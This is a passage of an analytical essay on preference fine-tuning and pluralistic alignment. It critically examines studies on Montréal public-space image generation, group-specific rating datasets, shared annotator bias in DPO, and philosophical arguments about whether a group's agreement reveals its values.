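| Invitingness | Greenery, open layouts, communal areas |
| Inclusivity | Support for cultural or religious needs, signs in several languages |
| Diversity | Different groups of people, a range of uses |

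Residents, working with architects and computer scientists, wrote 440 prompts describing public spaces, and GPT-4o wrote about 2,900 more. Stable Diffusion XL generated up to 20 images for each prompt, and software kept the four that looked least alike. Eighteen annotators then compared pairs of images. For each pair, the annotation website showed three randomly chosen criteria out of six, each with a slider from −1 (the left image is much better) through 0 (neutral) to +1 (the right image is much better).

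DPO needs one chosen and one rejected image, so the researchers reduced the three sliders to a single label. The image an annotator preferred on two of the three criteria became the chosen one. This majority vote was across the criteria in one person's answers, not across people. For example, an annotator who found the left image safer and more comfortable but the right image more inclusive counted as choosing the left. The researchers left neutral answers out of training.

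The researchers trained for 1,500 steps of 64 comparisons each, or nearly three passes through the 35,510 comparisons. They set β to 5,000, which isn't comparable with the 0.1 often used for language models because β in image models multiplies very small differences in how accurately the model removes noise from an image.

### What residents chose

At a workshop after training, residents compared images from the tuned model with images from the original. They chose the tuned model 700 times and the original 300 times, and were neutral roughly 1,100 times. These figures add up to 2,100, but Mushkani, Nayak and colleagues give a total of 2,200, so their percentages (32%, 14% and 50%) add up to only 96%. Two later accounts by Mushkani (2026), *Pluralistic-Alignment Urbanism* and the doctoral thesis *The urban right to AI*, give the total as 2,100, which makes the shares 33%, 14% and 52%.

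The tuned model therefore won 70% of the comparisons in which residents had a preference, but only a third of all comparisons. Counting each neutral answer as half a win gives the model a win rate of 60%. The 70% figure is the best evidence of which way the model moved, since two identical models would each win about half of the decided comparisons. The one-third figure better indicates how often residents would notice an improvement.

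In *Pluralistic-Alignment Urbanism*, Mushkani gives a 95% confidence interval of 67% to 73% for the tuned model's share of decided comparisons. This is probably too narrow, because the calculation treats all the comparisons as independent when they came from 25 people. If two choices by the same person had a correlation of 0.05, the interval would widen to about 65% to 75%. That is still well above half, so the model almost certainly moved toward what this group chooses. Only 18 people annotated the training data, so at least seven of the 25 were new, and the model didn't move only toward the people who trained it.

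Most participants modestly preferred the tuned model. The two exceptions, who had joined the project late, showed no preference. Mushkani and colleagues suggest that missing the workshops that defined the criteria may have affected how these two saw the images. They may also have had different tastes, and two people are too few to tell which explanation is right. Some annotators with mobility problems favored the tuned model more often than others did, but one participant with a disability favored it less. No single demographic trait explained the differences.

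The neutral answers are harder to interpret. Annotators were told to leave the slider in the middle if both images suited the criterion equally well or if neither did, and some may also have left it there because they couldn't tell. Mushkani argues that neutral answers show where a comparison has no definite answer, and that a city should respond to a high neutral rate with a review or a public discussion instead of more tuning. This seems sensible as policy, but a neutral answer isn't a disagreement. If every resident is neutral about two images, they all agree, but neither image has a majority for a model to learn from.

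### Why Comfort moved more than Inclusivity

Answers shifted more strongly toward the tuned model on the criteria of Comfort and Invitingness, while those on Inclusivity and Diversity were more often neutral. Mushkani and colleagues note that Comfort and Invitingness also had more training annotations, and suggest that more data might improve the results.

But annotators partly determined the amount of data themselves. Each criterion was equally likely to appear, and annotators had to answer only one of the three they saw. They reported that Inclusivity was more subjective, and it received the fewest annotations. Whatever made Inclusivity hard to judge may therefore also have caused the shortage of data. If so, collecting more of the same annotations would help less than the pattern suggests.

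The researchers' measure of movement also favors criteria with few neutral answers. They report the average tendency toward the tuned model, where 1 means always choosing it and −1 means always choosing the original. Suppose residents who have a preference choose the tuned model 70% of the time on both Comfort and Inclusivity, but 40% of answers are neutral on Comfort and 70% on Inclusivity. If neutral answers count as zero, the average is 0.6 × (0.7 − 0.3) = 0.24 for Comfort and 0.3 × (0.7 − 0.3) = 0.12 for Inclusivity. Comfort appears to have moved twice as far, although the tuned model won the same share of non-neutral answers on both. Reporting that share for each criterion would be fairer.

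Several findings suggest that neutral ratings depend on how visible a quality is in an image. Annotators were already neutral more often about Inclusivity in the original dataset, where both images came from the untuned model, so the high neutral rate in the evaluation isn't a sign that training failed on this criterion in particular. In interviews, participants said that subtle or symbolic elements were not always easy to see.

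Annotators also gave fewer neutral answers when the images came from prompts residents had written than when they came from GPT-4o's prompts. The criteria were the same in both cases, so neutrality depends on what the images show as well as on how people feel about a criterion. But the two sets of prompts may have differed in subject, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of visibility.

The instructions may have made things worse for Diversity. Annotators were supposed to judge only the urban space and disregard the people and animals in it. But Diversity includes the presence of different social groups, and people are the most obvious evidence of that in a picture. Annotators who followed the instructions had to infer diversity from buildings and amenities.

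The model also has to be able to draw the qualities annotators prefer. Mushkani and colleagues found that the tuned model often produced clearer walkways and seating, but that ramps, tactile paving and signs in several languages appeared inconsistently. They also trained separate versions on single criteria, and the version trained on Accessibility added more stairs when prompted for a shopping mall with wide aisles and ramps. Even if annotators all agreed that ramps are better than stairs, a model that can't reliably tell the two apart would learn little from their preferences.

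The conversion to a single label may also have disadvantaged Inclusivity. Some participants found Safety and Comfort hard to separate, so their answers on those criteria probably often matched. If an annotator's answers on Comfort, Safety and Invitingness always favored the same image, and the answers on the other three criteria were independent coin tosses, the final label would match the Comfort answer in 92.5% of comparisons that show Comfort. It would match the Inclusivity answer in only 67.5% of comparisons that show Inclusivity, because the linked answers would often outnumber it. This is like randomly flipping 7.5% of the Comfort answers and 32.5% of the Inclusivity answers, which would shrink the majority's margin by 15% and 65% respectively. The model would therefore learn much more about Comfort, even if residents agreed equally strongly about both criteria.

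The real effect is probably smaller, because inclusivity would be correlated with some of the other criteria. In Street Review, a related project in which Montréal residents rated photographs of streets, inclusivity scores had a correlation of 0.55 with accessibility scores and 0.54 with aesthetics scores.

Street Review also comes closest to measuring agreement on the LIVS criteria. In the thesis, Mushkani reports that residents agreed more about some easily visible qualities than about social ones such as inclusivity. Inclusivity therefore had low agreement in Street Review and little movement in LIVS, as the agreement hypothesis predicts. But the two projects used different participants, images and rating scales, and the samples were small (12 people in one Street Review study and 28 in another). Both results could also occur because inclusivity is hard to see in images, which would give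 people little basis for agreeing and the model little to learn.

Mushkani and colleagues report how much the slider answers varied on each criterion, with higher variance on some, including Inclusivity. But variance doesn't measure agreement between annotators. If they all strongly preferred the left image in the same half of the pairs and the right image in the other half, the variance would be very high even though they agreed perfectly. The dataset is available to researchers, who could calculate agreement on each criterion wherever two annotators judged the same pair.

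### Models trained on one group's ratings

In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained separate models on ratings from different social groups. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany, who each read five prompts about gender and a language model's response to each. The model had no safety filter and was sometimes told to answer as, for example, an empathetic person or someone who believes in patriarchy. Participants rated each response from 1 to 5 on toxicity, emotional awareness and three other qualities. On average, about three people rated each of the 1,761 responses, and their ratings differed in 85% of cases.

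The researchers created comparisons for DPO by treating the better-rated response as chosen and the worse-rated one as rejected. Each participant saw only five responses drawn at random, so the two ratings in most comparisons probably came from different people. Some comparisons may therefore reflect differences in how strict the raters were rather than in how good the responses were.

The researchers repeated each of their four experiments with seven language models of 1 to 14 billion parameters, all without safety filters, and pooled the results. GPT-4o-mini scored the tuned models' outputs for toxicity on a scale from 0 to 1 and for emotional awareness as either 0 or 1. Two human experts assessed 50 of the responses and agreed with these scores 85% of the time on average.

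The first experiment compared three pairs of groups, using an equal number of ratings from each group in a pair. The researchers also calculated Krippendorff's alpha within each group, but only for toxicity.

| Groups | Alpha on toxicity | Quality that GPT-4o-mini scored | Difference between the tuned models |
|---|---|---|---|
| White and Black | 0.35 and 0.44 | Emotional awareness | 0.046 higher with White participants' ratings |
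| Liberal and Conservative | 0.39 and 0.33 | Emotional awareness | 0.049 higher with Liberals' ratings |
| Female and male | 0.38 and 0.38 | Toxicity | 0.035 lower with women's ratings |

Higher agreement went with the better score for political orientation but with the worse score for ethnicity. Neither result is very informative, because alpha measures agreement about toxicity while the score measures emotional awareness, and a group might agree about one but not the other. Only the gender comparison uses the same quality for both figures. The two groups there had equal alphas but produced different models, so something other than agreement must explain the difference.

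The alphas are also quite uncertain. The 138 Black participants gave 690 toxicity ratings. If these were spread at random over the 1,761 responses, about 105 responses would have two or more Black raters, and only those can count toward alpha. Treating alpha like an ordinary correlation gives a standard error of about 0.08, nearly as large as the gap between the Black and White groups' alphas.

Even if the gap is real, it is too small to have much effect on training. Under the assumptions of the Spearman-Brown formula, the correlation between one member's rating and the group's shared view is the square root of alpha, which is 0.59 for White participants and 0.66 for Black participants. Other differences between the groups could easily mask a difference this modest.

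A more serious problem is that GPT-4o-mini's scores don't measure movement toward the group. Black participants had 44% higher odds than White participants of giving the same response a higher rating for emotional awareness. GPT-4o-mini then gave the model trained on Black participants' ratings a lower score for emotional awareness. The model may have learned less, or it may have learned Black participants' standard well while GPT-4o-mini applied a different one.

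Training only on toxicity ratings also raised models' emotional awareness scores by 0.068, compared with 0.083 for training on emotional awareness ratings. The difference was not statistically significant, which makes it doubtful that the scores depend much on what people said about emotional awareness. Much of the improvement may be a general move away from hostile or careless replies, which either kind of rating would encourage.

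### Majority votes, averages and the amount of data

In another of the four experiments, Ali and colleagues combined the toxicity ratings in five ways and trained a separate set of models on each. They report that keeping every rating reduced toxicity 53% more than majority voting did, and conclude that disagreement among raters contains meaningful information.

| How the researchers combined ratings | Approximate number of labels | Change in toxicity |
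|---|---|---|
| Kept every rating | 5,475 | −0.242 |
| Averaged the ratings and rounded | 1,761 | −0.229 |
| Took the most common rating, breaking ties at random | 1,761 | −0.158 |
| Used one rater's answer | 1,761 | −0.146 |
| Kept only unanimous ratings | 260 | −0.039 |

The label counts follow from the dataset's size and overall disagreement rate. Ali and colleagues don't report making the datasets the same size, so keeping every rating seems to have provided about three times as many labels as majority voting. But the number of labels can't be the main reason for the 53%, because averaging produces the same number of labels as majority voting and achieves about 85% of the improvement.

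The success of averaging also casts doubt on the researchers' explanation. An average of 3 could come from three neutral raters or from one at each end of the scale and one in the middle, so it hides disagreement as a majority vote does. If training had to include the disagreement to work well, averaging should have done much worse than keeping every rating.

A more likely explanation is that majority voting works badly with three raters and five options. Suppose researchers ask three people whether a response is toxic, and they answer "disagree", "agree" and "strongly agree". No answer has a majority, so the researchers' rule picks one of the three at random. The average, 3.7, rounds to "agree", which is a reasonable summary. Majority voting was only slightly better than using one person's rating, as one would expect if it often meant choosing a rating at random.

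How much a method reduces toxicity seems to depend on how many of the collected ratings it uses. Keeping every rating and averaging both use all 5,475 ratings. Majority voting ignores some, using one rater's answer ignores about two-thirds, and keeping only unanimous cases leaves about 800. The reduction in toxicity shrinks in the same order.

Training on the unanimous dataset moved the models least, even though its annotators agreed on every rating. This suggests that discarding contested cases isn't enough to get better results. It doesn't show that agreement is unhelpful, because the dataset was so small. The researchers could have separated the effects of agreement and size by also training on 260 responses chosen at random. The unanimous ratings may also have been mostly of one kind, such as ratings of obviously harmless responses, which would leave few pairs of a better and a worse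 response for DPO training.

The amount of data may also explain part of the result on rating scales. Ali and colleagues used the same answers to compare the original five-point scale with a three-point version and a binary one. Toxicity fell by 0.242 with the five-point scale, 0.225 with the three-point scale and 0.198 with the binary scale, so they describe the five-point scale as 22% more effective than the binary one. But merging categories such as "agree" and "strongly agree" creates ties, and DPO can't learn a preference from two responses with the same rating. The binary version also left out neutral ratings, which may have further reduced the number of usable comparisons.

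The last experiment compared DPO with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method that samples several outputs for each prompt and favors those that score above the average for that prompt. When the researchers trained on toxicity and emotional awareness together, DPO reduced toxicity by 0.159 and GRPO by 0.020. That gap is about four times as large as the gap between models trained on women's and men's toxicity ratings. GRPO may have been at a disadvantage because it needs a score for every new output. Participants had rated only the original responses, and it isn't clear how the researchers applied those ratings to new ones. Still, the result is a reason not to compare movement across studies that used different training methods, since the method may affect the result more than the group does.

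### Ranking the explanations

Visibility is the best-supported explanation for why some criteria moved more than others in Montréal. It accounts for the neutral answers before training, the effect of the prompts and the model's trouble with ramps and signs. It is less obviously relevant to toxicity, which people can usually recognise in a text.

Differences in the amount of data could explain the order of results across the five ways of combining ratings and the pattern across the LIVS criteria. They could also explain Imai and colleagues' finding that ordinary DPO tended to separate chosen from rejected outputs less widely for smaller groups of annotators. But the researchers didn't vary the amount of data while keeping everything else the same in any of these cases. The amount of data also can't explain the differences between Ali and colleagues' groups, because both groups in each pair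 supplied the same number of ratings.

Those group comparisons give some support to starting distance, meaning how far the untuned model is from what a group wants. Women rated the original responses as more toxic than men did. Liberal and White participants rated them as less emotionally aware than Conservative and Black participants did, respectively. In all three comparisons, the group that rated the responses more harshly produced the model with the better score, while agreement predicted the better score in only one.

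Three comparisons are very few, though, and the researchers chose them because the groups' average ratings differed. The harsher groups' standards might also be closer to GPT-4o-mini's, which would raise their models' scores even if those models moved no further toward their groups than the others did. Harshness alone shouldn't affect DPO, which learns only from how responses compare, so the harsher groups would also have to choose differently between responses or distinguish them more clearly.

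Agreement ranks last on this evidence, mainly because these experiments did not test it fairly. The alphas ranged only from 0.33 to 0.44, so even a real effect would be hard to detect. There are still good theoretical reasons to expect agreement to matter, and visibility may work partly by increasing it. People who can see a bench are more likely to agree about whether it is comfortable than people who have to guess.

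To separate agreement from visibility, researchers would need to find cases that have one without the other. Mushkani mentions that the model may add police or security guards when a prompt mentions safety, which can change what safety means to people whom the police treat differently. Guards are easy to see and draw, but residents may well disagree about them. Most residents probably want ramps, but the model draws them unreliably.

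| | Residents probably agree | Residents probably disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to see and draw | Benches, clear walkways | Police or security guards |
| Hard to see or draw | Ramps, tactile paving | Symbols of cultural belonging |

Researchers could collect the same number of votes on each kind of feature, ask several residents about each pair to measure agreement, and train a separate model on each set of votes. Residents would then compare each tuned model with the original. The researchers would also check how often the original already drew each feature well, to account for differences in how much room there was to improve. If agreement matters more than visibility, votes about ramps should move the model further than votes about guards. If visibility matters more, votes about guards should move it further, even if only a narrow majority of residents wanted the change.

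## What a group's agreement shows about its values

A model that has moved toward what a group chooses has not necessarily moved toward what the group values. The case for thinking that the two usually go together runs roughly as follows:

1. When an annotator chooses one output over another, the choice expresses something the annotator values, apart from any mistakes.
2. Pooling many annotators' choices cancels the mistakes.
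3. The annotators represent the group whose values the model should reflect.
4. A wide, stable majority is therefore evidence of a value that the group shares.

The conclusion is modest. A group's agreement is evidence that its members share a value, but not proof, so showing that majorities are sometimes wrong doesn't refute the conclusion. A good objection has to describe conditions under which a group would agree just as strongly without sharing the value.

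### Do choices express values?

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that preferences represent values poorly. A preference is only an ordering of two options. Values, according to the paper, are concepts such as honesty, humor or helpfulness, and people construct their preferences from them. The paper suggests modelling a decision in three steps: a person evaluates the options by several such concepts, weighs the results against each other as far as possible, and then decides, which is the only step a comparison records.

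Two annotators can make the same choice for different reasons. When a user is panicking about a presentation, one annotator may choose a sympathetic reply because it is warm, and another because it suggests a single practice run. They would disagree about a warm reply that contained no advice.

Wide majorities can even be the least informative. If output A is both warmer and more useful than output B, everyone who cares about either quality will choose A, however they weigh the two. Only a choice between a warm reply and a useful one would show which quality they prefer, and that choice might well split the group. A developer who kept only the comparisons with wide majorities would learn that people like both qualities, but not which matters more to them.

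A similar problem affects tests of models. *Whose Alignment?* (2026), which studies models making decisions for organizations, reports a domain in which models had similar output accuracy even though their decision processes matched the organization's values to very different degrees.

People may have no ranking for some choices. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of someone who must either stay in a democratic country at severe risk of poverty or move to a country with material security but no political freedom. The person may be unable to call either option better, yet not consider them equal. A form with only two buttons would still record a vote. Montréal's residents could leave the slider at neutral, and some of the PRISM annotators who contradicted themselves probably had no preference to report. Such votes do little harm if they split evenly, but they could all go the same way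 if one output is longer or comes first on the screen.

Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, raises a different doubt. Even firm preferences can be a poor guide to what is good, because people may want things that harm them, want to restrict or hurt others, or adapt their wishes to what they expect to get. He is writing about behavior in general, and few comparisons of chatbot replies involve addiction or malice. Adaptation is more relevant, and agreement doesn't rule it out. If everyone in a town has dealt only with curt officials, they may all accept a curt answer about housing benefits and not miss the explanation it left out.

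What a vote shows also depends on the question annotators were asked. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that RLHF usually asks annotators whether an output is helpful or follows instructions, so they judge it by a standard instead of saying what they want for themselves. In a hypothetical example, most users say they would enjoy a model that could generate copyrighted short stories. Their agreement is good evidence that they would enjoy it, but poor evidence about whether the model is acceptable overall, which also depends on the claims of copyright holders.

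This is a partial defence of the first premise. If annotators share a standard of helpfulness, their agreement is evidence of what that standard requires in cases like the ones they judged. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept learned rewards for narrow tasks such as buying groceries or solving mathematics homework, where people readily trade one value against another, but they don't think those rewards will generalise to an assistant that helps someone for a long time in many parts of life.

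The strongest defence of comparisons is practical. Padmakumar and colleagues note that comparisons are cheap to collect and that training on them has been surprisingly good at making models friendlier, more helpful and better at interpreting what users mean. They expect developers to keep using the method even if it isn't the best one. The method's success, unlike its low cost, is some evidence that choices and values are connected. If they were unrelated, it would be strange for people to find the resulting models more helpful.

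Zhi-Xuan and colleagues don't propose discarding comparisons either. They treat people's stated preferences as information about what people care about, but object to making those preferences the target of training. This distinction matters most when the majority's choice conflicts with the standard annotators should have applied.

### When everyone makes the same mistake

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe such a conflict. If most of the people who judge harmfulness are insensitive to antisemitic tropes or sexually demeaning images, a model trained on their judgments will almost certainly cause harm. The second premise fails here because pooling judgments doesn't cancel errors that share a cause.

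Ferrara and colleagues tested how a shared bias affects DPO by introducing one into simulated annotators' votes. They took prompts and pairs of answers from UltraFeedback and signed each answer with a first name associated with either women or men, and with either Black or white people. Sixty simulated annotators then voted on the pairs, with four voting on each. On average, they favored names associated with women and names associated with Black people by about 1.0 in log-odds. Between two equally good answers, an annotator with that bias would choose the one with the favored name 73% of the time.

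The table shows how often each model signed with a favored name. BA-DPO is the researchers' correction, and the version shown here uses a single bias estimate for all annotators.

| Model | Favored names | Before | After DPO | After BA-DPO | Share of DPO's shift removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | Women's | 50% | 96% | 55% | 89% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | Black-coded | 52% | 99% | 61% | 81% |
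| Llama-3.1-8B | Women's | 47% | 97% | 49% | 95% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Black-coded | 52% | 99% | 56% | 93% |

BA-DPO works by adding a bias term to the Bradley-Terry formula:

$$P_k(A \succ B) = \sigma\big(r(A) - r(B) + \theta_k(\delta_A - \delta_B)\big)$$

Here δ is 1 if an output has the attribute and 0 if it doesn't, and θ_k is annotator k's bias toward that attribute. Suppose θ is 1 for everyone, the answers are equally good, and the model gives them equal scores. The formula then predicts that the favored name will win 73% of the time. Each vote for that name pushes the model with a strength of 0.27, and each vote against it pushes back with a strength of 0.73. Because 73% of the votes are for the name and 27% are against it, the pushes cancel and the model doesn't change. In the experiment, BA-DPO also matched DPO on answer quality, which a reward model scored after the researchers removed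 the signatures.

Disagreement among the annotators did little to prevent the bias. A third of them leaned against Black-coded names, so those names received only about 67% of the vote when the two answers were otherwise identical. DPO still raised the probability of a Black-coded name to 99%. Because the annotators' opposing preferences partly cancelled out, the bias also looked smaller than it was, so the correction removed less of it in the smaller model. Methods designed for disagreement did not solve the problem. Group-DRO, which gives more weight to groups that the model fits badly, removed at most 18% of either shift.

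Ferrara and colleagues also used MultiPref, which has human annotators. When one answer was at least one and a half times as long as the other, the longer one won about 73% of the time. DPO made the smaller model's answers 96 tokens longer and the larger model's 68 tokens longer. BA-DPO removed about half of each increase. It is hard to say whether half was the right amount, because longer answers are sometimes better.

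The same data show that agreement can be a poor predictor of how much fine-tuning will change a model. Answers with Markdown formatting also won about 73% of the time, yet DPO barely changed how often the models used it. Two majorities of almost the same size, from the same annotators and comparisons, had very different effects.

Nobody can tell a shared bias from real quality by looking at votes, so somebody has to name the attribute and decide how much of it a model should show. By default, the researchers stay near the reference model's rate, which preserves any bias that model already had. A developer can instead set a target, such as using each kind of name half the time. Ferrara and colleagues call this a normative decision that can't be made from the labels.

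Higher agreement makes a shared bias more dangerous because DPO responds only to the vote share, whether it reflects a common value or a common bias. At β = 0.1, the factor of 58 for a 60% majority becomes about 3.5 billion for a 90% majority. The usual checks also give better results as the bias spreads. Kappa rises, two halves of the panel agree more often, and reliability weighting gives the few unbiased annotators less weight, as if they were careless.

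A defender of the second premise can reply that shared bias is not always a serious possibility. If nearly everyone prefers the answer that gives the correct dose of a medicine, there is little reason to look for a hidden cause. When a developer suspects a particular bias, they can test for it with pairs of answers that differ only in the feature thought to cause it. If people choose between identical answers by the name at the bottom, quality can't be the reason. This test works well for names but badly for length, because lengthening an answer also changes its content. Ferrara and colleagues suggest estimating the shared bias from a small set of judgments by unbiased annotators, but the developer has to know who is unbiased.

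### Who counts as the group

Suppose 100 counsellors and 100 engineers compare a sympathetic reply with a brisk one. Ninety of the counsellors prefer the sympathetic reply, and 90 of the engineers prefer the brisk one. Two randomly chosen members of the same group agree 82% of the time, but the pooled vote is tied at 100 to 100.

Changing the mix of annotators changes both the majority and the strength of training, even though nobody changes their mind.

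| Annotators | Share preferring the sympathetic reply | Factor by which DPO multiplies its odds at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Counsellors only | 90% | 3.5 billion |
| Three counsellors for every engineer | 70% | 4,800 |
| Equal numbers | 50% | 1 |
| Three engineers for every counsellor | 30% | 1/4,800 |
| Engineers only | 10% | 1/3.5 billion |

A defender of the argument can limit its conclusion to say that the counsellors' agreement is evidence only of what counsellors value. That seems right, but it leaves open which group the model should follow. The level of agreement can't answer that question, because a developer can always raise it by choosing a smaller group. For example, the 100 people who prefer the sympathetic reply, 90 counsellors and 10 engineers, agree with each other completely.

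Gabriel thinks a fair procedure has to set both the boundary and the principles. Reasonable people will keep disagreeing about morality, so even someone who had found the true moral theory could not build it into AI without imposing it on others. He considers three procedures for choosing principles that people could accept despite their differences.

One is to look for an overlapping consensus, meaning principles that people with different outlooks all endorse for their own reasons. Human rights are his main example. The counsellors and engineers might both accept that a reply should never mock a frightened user, the counsellors out of kindness and the engineers because mockery wastes time. On this view, their reasons can differ as long as they mean the same thing by the principle and still endorse it after seeing it in practice.

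Gabriel warns that this kind of agreement can be superficial. He cites a review of 84 sets of AI ethics guidelines, which found that they converged on five principles, including fairness and privacy. But the meaning given to these principles differed substantially between guidelines. Companies wrote the largest share, and Africa, Central Asia, and South and Central America had little representation. The apparent consensus therefore depended partly on vague wording and partly on who was included.

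Another procedure, the philosopher John Rawls's veil of ignorance, is to consider what people would choose if they didn't know their own beliefs or position in society. Someone who might turn out to be either a counsellor or an engineer would have good reason to reject a rule that always favoured one profession. Gabriel expects that people behind the veil would want AI to be safe and open to human control, and might insist that it benefit the worst-off.

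The third option, social choice, combines people's actual views by adding them up or through voting and discussion. Adding up preferences, like pooling comparisons, can produce cycles and loses information about how strongly people hold each preference. Gabriel also notes that it ignores how benefits are distributed. Voting and discussion are more promising for choosing broad principles, but somebody still has to decide who gets a vote.

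In *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) ask how a single model could serve people who disagree. They define three forms of pluralism, each of which requires someone to make a different decision: which answers count as reasonable, which perspectives the model can be steered to reflect, or which population's distribution of answers it should match.

| Form | What the model does | In the example | What someone has to decide |
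|---|---|---|---|
| Overton | Presents all the reasonable answers | Offers both approaches in one reply | Which answers are reasonable |
| Steerable | Faithfully adopts a requested perspective | Gives each user the kind of reply they ask for | Which perspectives users may request |
| Distributional | Gives each answer as often as a population would | Gives each kind of reply half the time | Which population to match |

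If the model always gives one kind of reply, or picks between the two kinds at random, people get the reply they prefer half the time on average. Steering by profession raises this to 90%, and steering by individual preference could raise it to 100%. Steerable pluralism is therefore the natural choice when each user receives a separate reply. It is less useful for a design that everyone must share, such as a public square.

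Overton pluralism doesn't require choosing between the two groups, but Sorensen and colleagues note that it can create false balance if the range of reasonable answers is too wide. It may be the easiest to combine with current training. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) mentions a view that ordinary alignment is compatible with it, since long answers often include several perspectives, and *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) uses RLHF to train a single small model to give such answers.

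Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reject the idea that there has to be one group. They propose many AI systems, each following standards negotiated by the people with a stake in it. They also suggest that the people with most at stake should sometimes have more than an equal vote. Copyright holders might get a veto over uses of their work, and the people most exposed to a harm might be the ones to judge it. One justification is fairness, and another is that these people often know more about the harm.

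If most annotators have never used a wheelchair, they may agree that a street is accessible because they don't notice the kerb. Their agreement is then a shared mistake, and correcting it requires asking different people.

### Writing a statement that a group can accept

*The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021) argues that a consensus on principles for AI has real value only if it results from deep and inclusive discussion. Preference comparisons involve no discussion. Each annotator chooses alone from options that somebody else wrote, so a group split between two options may never see a third that most of its members would accept.

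Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, trained a model to write such an option. Small groups of people in Britain each wrote a short opinion on a question such as whether to lower speed limits. A language model with 70 billion parameters drafted 16 statements from these opinions. Unlike reward models trained on pooled data, the one used here predicted how much each person would agree with each draft, based on that person's written opinion. The system then picked the draft with the highest average predicted agreement.

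To test the system, the researchers asked people in groups of four to rate three of its statements and the other three members' opinions. Participants rated their favorite statement above their favorite opinion 65% of the time, and 59.5% of the time on topics the system had not been trained on. This comparison favors the model, because participants had written their opinions to state a view, not to find a compromise. A fairer comparison would be with a compromise written by a person who had read all the opinions.

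In a separate test, group members started on different sides in about half of the rounds. In 41% of those rounds, the model produced a statement that every member at least somewhat agreed with. Some of this agreement may come from vagueness, since people more easily accept a statement that commits them to less. In one randomly chosen example about speed limits, one participant wanted them lowered, another wanted some of the lower limits reduced, and a third thought they were mainly fine. The model's statement described current limits as appropriate and called for stricter enforcement and more education about the effects of speeding. It included the first participant's concerns about fuel and pollution but not the proposal to lower the limits.

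The researchers also tested whether the statements depended on whose opinions the model received. They secretly left out the opinions of one or two of the five members. The excluded members' agreement was 0.47 points lower on a seven-point scale, though their ratings of the statements' quality were not reliably lower. The model was therefore responding to the opinions it received, not just writing statements anyone would like. But half a point is a modest difference, so much of the statements' appeal probably didn't depend on whether a member's opinion was included. Bakker and colleagues warn that someone could present one of these statements as unanimous when a minority rejects it.

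Later methods apply a similar idea to a model's general behavior. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point to collective constitutional AI and moral graph elicitation, both from 2024, as steps toward training assistants on explicit principles instead of preferences. People can discuss and amend a principle, which is hard to do with thousands of separate votes.

### Keeping the disagreement open

Discussion can also reveal what kind of disagreement a group has. In *Negotiative Alignment*, Mushkani, Berard and Koseki (2025) worked with 35 Montréal residents, including wheelchair users, older people and LGBTQIA2+ residents. Twelve of them rated pictures of 20 streets, first alone and then in small groups. Talking resolved some disagreements that came from missing information, such as whether a street had a ramp, but not those rooted in identity or cultural experience.

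This is close to the test that repeated voting can't provide, because participants learned something new before they answered again. The evidence is thin, however. The researchers conclude that disagreement follows social groups rather than being random, but in their summary of the ratings each group has two people. Two wheelchair users who give a street the lowest accessibility score are probably reporting a real obstacle, but two people's views on a street's beauty reveal much less about their group.

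For the disagreements that remain, Mushkani and colleagues propose repeated bargaining. Each group starts with a weight, and a program finds the option with the highest weighted score. The program then adjusts the weights in response to the remaining disagreements and repeats the calculation, recording each change. People who lose out can see from the record when and why the process overrode them.

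The researchers tried a small version on one street's inclusivity score. Five groups had rated the street between 1.7 and 2.0 out of 4, while LGBTQIA2+ participants had given it 3.0. With equal weights, the average was 2.07. After one round, the LGBTQIA2+ weight rose from 17% to 33%, and the score rose to 2.22. In the next round, the score fell to 2.20.

Reliability weighting would instead have reduced the influence of the group that disagreed. Neither formula accounts for why that group disagreed. If the rating of 3.0 had been a mistake, the bargaining process would still have doubled its weight. The result is also a single number, so the disagreement is visible only in the record. Mushkani and colleagues acknowledge that the starting weights affect the outcome and that standard bargaining rules assume the parties have equal power.

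When participants rated the same street together, they gave it 2.6, which is higher than the separate ratings of five of the six groups. Some may have learned something from the discussion, and others may have given way. A formula that only reweights the original ratings can't predict either response.
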